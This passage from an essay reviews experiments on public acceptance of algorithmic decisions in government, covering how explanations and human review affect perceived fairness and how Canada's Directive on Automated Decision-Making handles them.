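When performance was equal on average, respondents chose the human more often, by 7.6 percentage points for pretrial release and 4.3 points for loans. But a majority would choose an algorithm over an otherwise identical human if its decisions led to a crime rate 8 points lower. Performance figures had nearly the same influence on choices whether they described a human or an algorithm, so respondents did not hold algorithms to a different standard.

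This is strong evidence that acceptance depends on performance, at least when people are shown the figures. To meet that condition, a real agency would have to measure its error rates and then persuade people to believe them. Bansak and Paulson also measured choices between two options, which is not quite the same as measuring trust, because a person may pick the better of two decision makers without trusting either.

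The preference for humans varied with respondents' beliefs about algorithms. In the pretrial scenario, about a third of respondents believed that algorithms are both fairer and better at keeping crime low in the real world, and they chose the algorithm 56 percent of the time. The 40 percent who believed the opposite chose the human 63 percent of the time. Some of the apparent dislike of algorithms may therefore be a prior expectation that they perform worse, which respondents did not fully set aside when they saw the figures.

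Fairness had surprisingly little effect on respondents' choices. Around a quarter named it as their top priority when asked directly, but in the pretrial choices, closing a 20-point gap between white and minority defendants mattered only as much to respondents as cutting wrongful jailing of both groups by 3 points. No improvement in fairness alone offset the preference for a human. Respondents had to work out the gap from two other numbers, which may have weakened its effect, but those who had more education or spent longer on the survey gave it no more weight. The result is relevant to the reasons survey, where respondents could endorse fairness without giving anything up.

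Vaguer information has a smaller effect. In a study released in October 2025, people in nationally representative samples from six countries chose between a human and an algorithm for ten decisions, most of which involved serious risks. A strong majority preferred humans in every country. A short description of the data behind the algorithm reduced that majority by 11 percentage points, and a short description of the human's expertise increased it by 3. With both descriptions, the majority fell by 8 points, the sum of the two separate effects. The 11-point drop is substantial, but most people still preferred a human.

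### Punishment, personal stakes and experience

The kind of decision also affects acceptance. In *Worse Than Human?*, people chose the algorithm 58 percent of the time for a bank loan but 44 percent for a traffic fine, averaged over all the prices, speeds and error rates. Bansak and Paulson's respondents also favored humans more strongly for pretrial release than for loans. People seem warier of algorithms that punish than of those that hand out benefits, although these decisions differ in other ways too. If this holds in Canada, adding an algorithm to tax audits should reduce support more than adding one to small business loans. Loewen's data could test this, but the lecture includes only the direction of the effect, which was the same for both.

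Loewen's respondents also had nothing at stake, since they judged a hospital as neither patients nor administrators. In *Trusting machines with morality*, Hüholt and Szech (2026) had participants make the decision themselves, in two experiments with 5,639 people. In the first, 800 people, mostly students in Germany, had to choose between donating a mosquito net for one child and donating vitamin A supplements for seven. The experimenters paid the donation for one participant in ten. Before choosing, participants could hand the decision to an AI or to another participant, depending on their group.

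Participants handed over the decision significantly more often when they could give it to an AI, the opposite of what the hospital vignette would suggest. They also rated AI's moral abilities higher when they had the option of delegating to it. Hüholt and Szech argue that people wanted to pass on responsibility and adjusted their beliefs to justify it. The experiment doesn't show what the people affected by a decision want, because the children had no say. But it suggests that officials who face hard choices may be keener to use an algorithm than the citizens who live with the results.

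Being subject to an algorithm's decision may change people's attitudes toward algorithms less than one would expect. In a field experiment that began in February 2023, researchers hired American workers on an online labor platform, and 1,502 completed the study. Either an algorithm or a member of the human resources team assigned each worker a task that paid $3 or a less attractive one that paid $1. The workers did not know that both tasks involved the same work. Several days later, an apparently unrelated employer asked them whether algorithms should replace humans in decisions such as parole, food stamps and immigrant visas.

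Having an algorithm as a boss made no detectable difference to participants' answers, whether it had given them the better task or the worse one. But participants with an algorithm as a boss were less satisfied with the assignment and put in less effort. Loewen may be right, in this limited sense, that trust doesn't follow performance, because being treated well by an algorithm didn't increase participants' support for algorithms in government. However, a $2 difference in pay from a private employer matters much less than a tax audit or a refused visa.

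The same experiment varied what the workers read during the task. Those who read mostly positive expert comments about AI became slightly more supportive of its use in government than those who read about fashion, by about 0.04 points on a standardised scale, and the difference remained several days later. People's views on government use of algorithms may therefore depend more on what they learn about algorithms in general than on how one algorithm has treated them.

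## Explanation, human review and the legitimacy of automated decisions

Loewen's known studies do not randomly vary the explanation people get for a decision or how closely an official reviews it. He made arguments about both in the lecture and in the panel discussion with Wendy Wong that followed. Other researchers have run experiments that do vary them.

### What Loewen and Wong think government owes people

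Loewen thinks government owes citizens explanations that companies don't owe their customers. In the Canada School of Public Service discussion, he said that a customer may have no right to know why General Motors recommends one car over another, but that a person may well feel entitled to an explanation when an agency puts them into one support programme instead of another.

He also thinks people expect a human to hear them when, for example, they appeal an employment insurance decision or apply for a government loan. They seem to give a decision more moral weight when a person has considered their case.

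Loewen's third argument is that the civil service already has the checks that algorithms need. An analyst studies a question and sends a recommendation up the chain to a deputy minister, who presents three options to the minister. An algorithm could help at any stage, and anyone could see what it contributed because officials document the other stages well. Someone at the top is always responsible for both the decision and how government reached it.

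This is convincing for decisions that reach a minister, such as how to divide a loan budget, but no minister looks at each tax return. When decisions are made in large numbers, the reviewer is usually an official with a long queue. Loewen's example of veterans' appeals, which he credits to Daniel Ho, shows how little time each case can get. At five minutes each, a judge could hear 84 appeals in a seven-hour day. Half-hour hearings would require six times as many judges, or an algorithm that settled five of every six appeals without a hearing. Officials who review an algorithm's decisions can also run out of time in the same way.

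Wong replied that consent to algorithmic government has to be explicit, meaningful and informed, including about the drawbacks. Clicking "accept" on a long list of terms doesn't qualify, because people have neither the time nor the legal knowledge to understand them. She also worried that an algorithm's mistakes can affect large numbers of people, as in the Dutch welfare case, and that people defer too much to machines, a tendency researchers call automation bias.

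Wong noticed a tension between automation bias and Loewen's finding that people distrust algorithms. Both can be true if the people who distrust algorithms are not the ones who rely on them too much. For example, a taxpayer may distrust the algorithm while the auditor who uses it every day trusts it too much.

### Do reasons make automated decisions seem fairer?

Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, tested Loewen's first argument with 4,250 people in Germany. Each participant read about three cases and the government's decision in each: an asylum seeker who wanted to move to a centre near his sister, a mother who wanted a bilingual daycare place for her daughter, and a student applying for a master's programme. Half the participants read decisions signed by an official, while the other half read unsigned decisions that began with a statement that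 the decision was fully automated.

The researchers also randomly assigned each participant one of five kinds of explanation. In the daycare case, where the answer was no, these were:

- **None:** only the decision.
- **Empty:** a statement that the authority allocates places under the applicable regulations.
- **General:** the criteria for allocating places, such as the capacity of the daycare centres the parent had chosen.
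- **Causal:** the general criteria, plus the fact that the centres this mother had chosen were full.
- **Counterfactual:** the general criteria, plus the fact that she could have received an offer if she had considered centres further away.

Participants rated the fairness of the outcome and of the procedure from 1 to 7, and the researchers averaged the two ratings. The table compares each combination with a human decision without reasons. The figures are sums of coefficients from Henning and Langenbach's regression, which adjusts for the case and for participants' age, gender, education and parenthood.

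| Explanation | Human decision | Automated decision | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −0.58 | 0.58 |
| Empty | +0.40 | −0.28 | 0.68 |
| General | +0.34 | −0.10 | 0.44 |
| Causal | +0.82 | +0.64 | 0.19 |
| Counterfactual | +0.74 | +0.53 | 0.21 |

Individual reasons shrank the gap by more than half, because they helped automated decisions more than human ones. The explanation also mattered more than who made the decision. People rated an automated decision with a causal explanation 0.64 points fairer than a human decision with no explanation, and about 0.3 points fairer than a human decision with only general criteria. German law allows some automated decisions to omit the reasons that officials would normally have to give. These results suggest this is a mistake, at least if the government wants people to see the decisions as fair.

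The gap persisted in the daycare case, at 0.26 points with causal reasons and 0.36 with counterfactual ones. In the other two cases the remaining difference was not statistically significant, but in the asylum seeker case it was around 0.2 points, so a small gap may well remain there too.

Loewen's second argument, about being heard, also has some support. Henning and Langenbach cite Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia's *Having Your Day in Robot Court* as evidence that a right to a hearing can make automated decisions seem fairer.

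More worryingly, the empty explanation also raised the ratings of both human and automated decisions, even though it told people nothing about the case. When an official rejected the student, people rated the empty explanation about as fair as the individual ones.

Participants also had no way to check whether a reason was true. The cases had simple criteria, so a true reason was easy to write, but one may not be available for a complex model. Wong gave the example of an image-recognition algorithm that was good at identifying a certain fish. It turned out to be detecting human fingers, because people usually hold that fish up for a photo. An explanation that mentioned the shape of the fish would have sounded reasonable but been false. The experiment gives no evidence that people would have rated it lower than a true one.

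### How much human review do people want?

Horvath, James and colleagues (2023), in *Citizens' acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, ran a conjoint experiment with 2,143 people in the UK in December 2019. Respondents chose between pairs of AI-assisted systems for processing work visas and parking permits. For parking, a random half read that officials had little discretion over who got a permit. The other half read that officials had a lot, because permits depended on need and caring responsibilities. The table shows, in percentage points, how much some features changed a system's chance of being chosen.

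| Change to the system | Visas | Parking, little discretion | Parking, much discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans make 75% of the decision instead of none | +4 | +3 | +1 |
| The algorithm is 99% accurate instead of 80% | +18 | +15 | +11 |
| No appeal is possible | −9 | −11 | −12 |
| No information about how the algorithm works | −3 | −5 | −3 |

Human involvement mattered surprisingly little, and its effect was clearly different from zero only in the visa case. Respondents cared far more about accuracy, and they valued the right to appeal at least twice as much as a large human share in the original decision. More human involvement didn't make people noticeably more tolerant of a system's faults, such as low accuracy or the lack of an appeal.

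When parking permit decisions involved much discretion, respondents seemed to slightly prefer a 25 percent human share to no human involvement or a larger share, although the evidence is weak. They may have worried that officials would play favorites when deciding who was needy enough.

The effects may be small partly because every version included a human. Even when the algorithm made "100%" of the decision, an administrator still processed the application. If people mainly want a human involved, increasing that person's share of the work wouldn't raise acceptance much.

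Newer experiments on courts fit this explanation. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, asked 7,651 people to judge decisions about bail, sentences and arbitration claims. Some decisions came from a human alone and some from an algorithm alone. In the rest, a human saw what the algorithm recommended but had the final say. As in other studies, people rated the algorithm alone as less fair than the human. Adding a human decision maker removed this gap, even when the human barely scrutinised the recommendation.

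Langenbach's seminar *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap* (2025) describes the design of one of these experiments, which had more than 4,800 observations. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a robot court, a human court or a hybrid court. In the human and hybrid courts, they also varied whether the judge reviewed the case thoroughly or briefly. A brief review was enough to close the fairness gap completely.

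In Loewen's Canadian experiment, people preferred existing procedures even though an official would still have made the final decision under the new ones. The two results may be compatible, because Loewen measured support for a change, while Chen and colleagues measured the fairness of a procedure already in operation. A person could consider a hybrid procedure fair and still see no reason to switch to it. People may also judge courts differently from tax offices.

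In a 2025 study in the UK, efficiency gains from AI raised people's trust but lowered their sense of control. If the study had measured only trust, the change would have looked like a clear improvement.

### Why acceptance can't show that review works

Suppose a benefits agency has officials check its algorithm's decisions, and 70 percent of the public calls this fair. If 70 percent would call it fair whether the checks were thorough or took a few seconds, the survey result is no evidence of how thorough the checks are.

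It also gives the agency a bad incentive. If thorough review takes 20 minutes per file and brief review takes 2, thorough review needs ten times the staff time without increasing acceptance. An agency that cared only about avoiding opposition, the concern behind most of Loewen's case for consent, would choose brief review. Chen and colleagues use the term "human-washing" for the danger that nominal oversight makes a flawed algorithm look legitimate.

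People may have sensible reasons for being satisfied with brief review. They may assume that a judge would catch the worst mistakes even at a glance, or care mostly that someone is answerable for the decision. Wanting accountability is reasonable, and a brief review may provide it. But such a review doesn't correct many errors, especially if automation bias makes reviewers defer to the algorithm.

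An agency can test whether human review works by mixing in files for which it already knows the right answer, some with a deliberately wrong recommendation, and counting how many of the wrong recommendations the reviewers catch. This is a better test than the rate at which reviewers overrule the algorithm. If they change 10 decisions in 1,000, the algorithm may have made only 10 mistakes, or it may have made 50 and the reviewers missed 40. The public's opinion of the procedure doesn't show how many mistakes reviewers catch either.

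### Legitimacy and the best reply for consent

As Stone and Mittelstadt argue, public approval doesn't make a procedure rightful. That depends on the procedure itself, including whether the law authorises it, whether its decisions rest on relevant facts and whether people can challenge its mistakes. The empty explanation in the German experiment made decisions seem fairer without changing how the authority reached them, so any arbitrary decision remained arbitrary.

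A procedure can also be defensible but unpopular. Loewen gives the example of speeding. Police might stop one in 5,000 cars that go 140 kilometres an hour on Highway 401 and fine the driver $300. Cameras could instead catch every speeding driver, and a fine of 6 cents each would raise the same amount ($300 / 5,000). This would be more consistent and easy to explain, but Loewen expects it to offend people, because they feel they have a different bargain with government about speeding than about cheating on income support, which they think nobody should get away with.

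The best defence of consent is that Loewen means agreement on reflection, which people can't give without knowing what they are agreeing to. Someone who accepts human review because they wrongly believe it catches most mistakes has not consented in this sense, just as a patient hasn't consented to an operation if the surgeon hid the risks. On this reading, human-washing doesn't produce consent, so it doesn't show that consent is worthless.

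I think this reply is largely right about what consent requires.

It also explains why public views matter at all. How many wrongful refusals to tolerate in exchange for faster decisions is partly a question of values, which experts have no special authority to settle. Researchers could test for this kind of agreement by telling a random half of respondents how many errors the reviewers catch and checking whether they still accept automated decisions.

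The reply is weaker where one group bears more of the harm, because a well-informed majority can agree to a system that treats a minority badly. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, human review closed the fairness gap completely among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals, a difference that an average over all participants could hide. When an audience member asked about communities that refuse consent because government has abused them, Wong said they are right to resist misuse such as bad policing with facial recognition. She wants government to judge any use of AI against existing rights, including equality before the law and access to social welfare, which protect people whether or not the majority approves of the system.

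### What Canada's directive requires

Canada's federal government regulates automated decision systems through the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* states that the rules also cover partial automation in which an officer makes the final decision, so they would apply to changes like the ones in Loewen's Canadian experiment.

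Before using a system, a department must complete a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, according to the Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The score places the system at one of four impact levels. Under the 2023 version of the directive, the main requirements are:

| | Lower impact levels | Higher impact levels |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | A published, general explanation of common results | A meaningful explanation to the client with any refusal of a benefit or service, or any regulatory action |
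| Human involvement | The system may decide without direct human involvement | Humans must be able to intervene at specific points, and a human must make the final decision |

According to its page *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*, the Secretariat planned to publish the results of a further review in late spring 2025, so the details may have changed since.

The rule on explanation fits the German results fairly well where the stakes are high, because people who are refused something get reasons with the decision. At the lower levels, the published explanation is closer to the general criteria in the experiment, which left most of the fairness gap. That may be acceptable when a decision's effects are brief and reversible, but a department could probably make its automated decisions seem much fairer by adding a sentence or two about the individual case.

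The rule on human involvement is easier to satisfy without achieving much. It requires a human to make the final decision in high-impact cases but doesn't specify how thorough the check must be, so an official who glanced at each recommendation and approved it might still comply. The directive also requires departments to test for bias before launch, monitor outcomes, train staff to review and oversee the system, and tell clients how they can challenge a decision. These requirements help, but none directly measures how many of the algorithm's mistakes reviewers catch.

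Loewen called himself a big fan of the directive and the assessment tool, but warned that they were made for one moment in time. He also pointed out that a department can check for bias only between groups it can identify. If an algorithm refuses loans to people because of an arbitrary trait nobody has thought to look for, the assessment won't detect the bias, and the official who signs the refusal probably won't notice it either.
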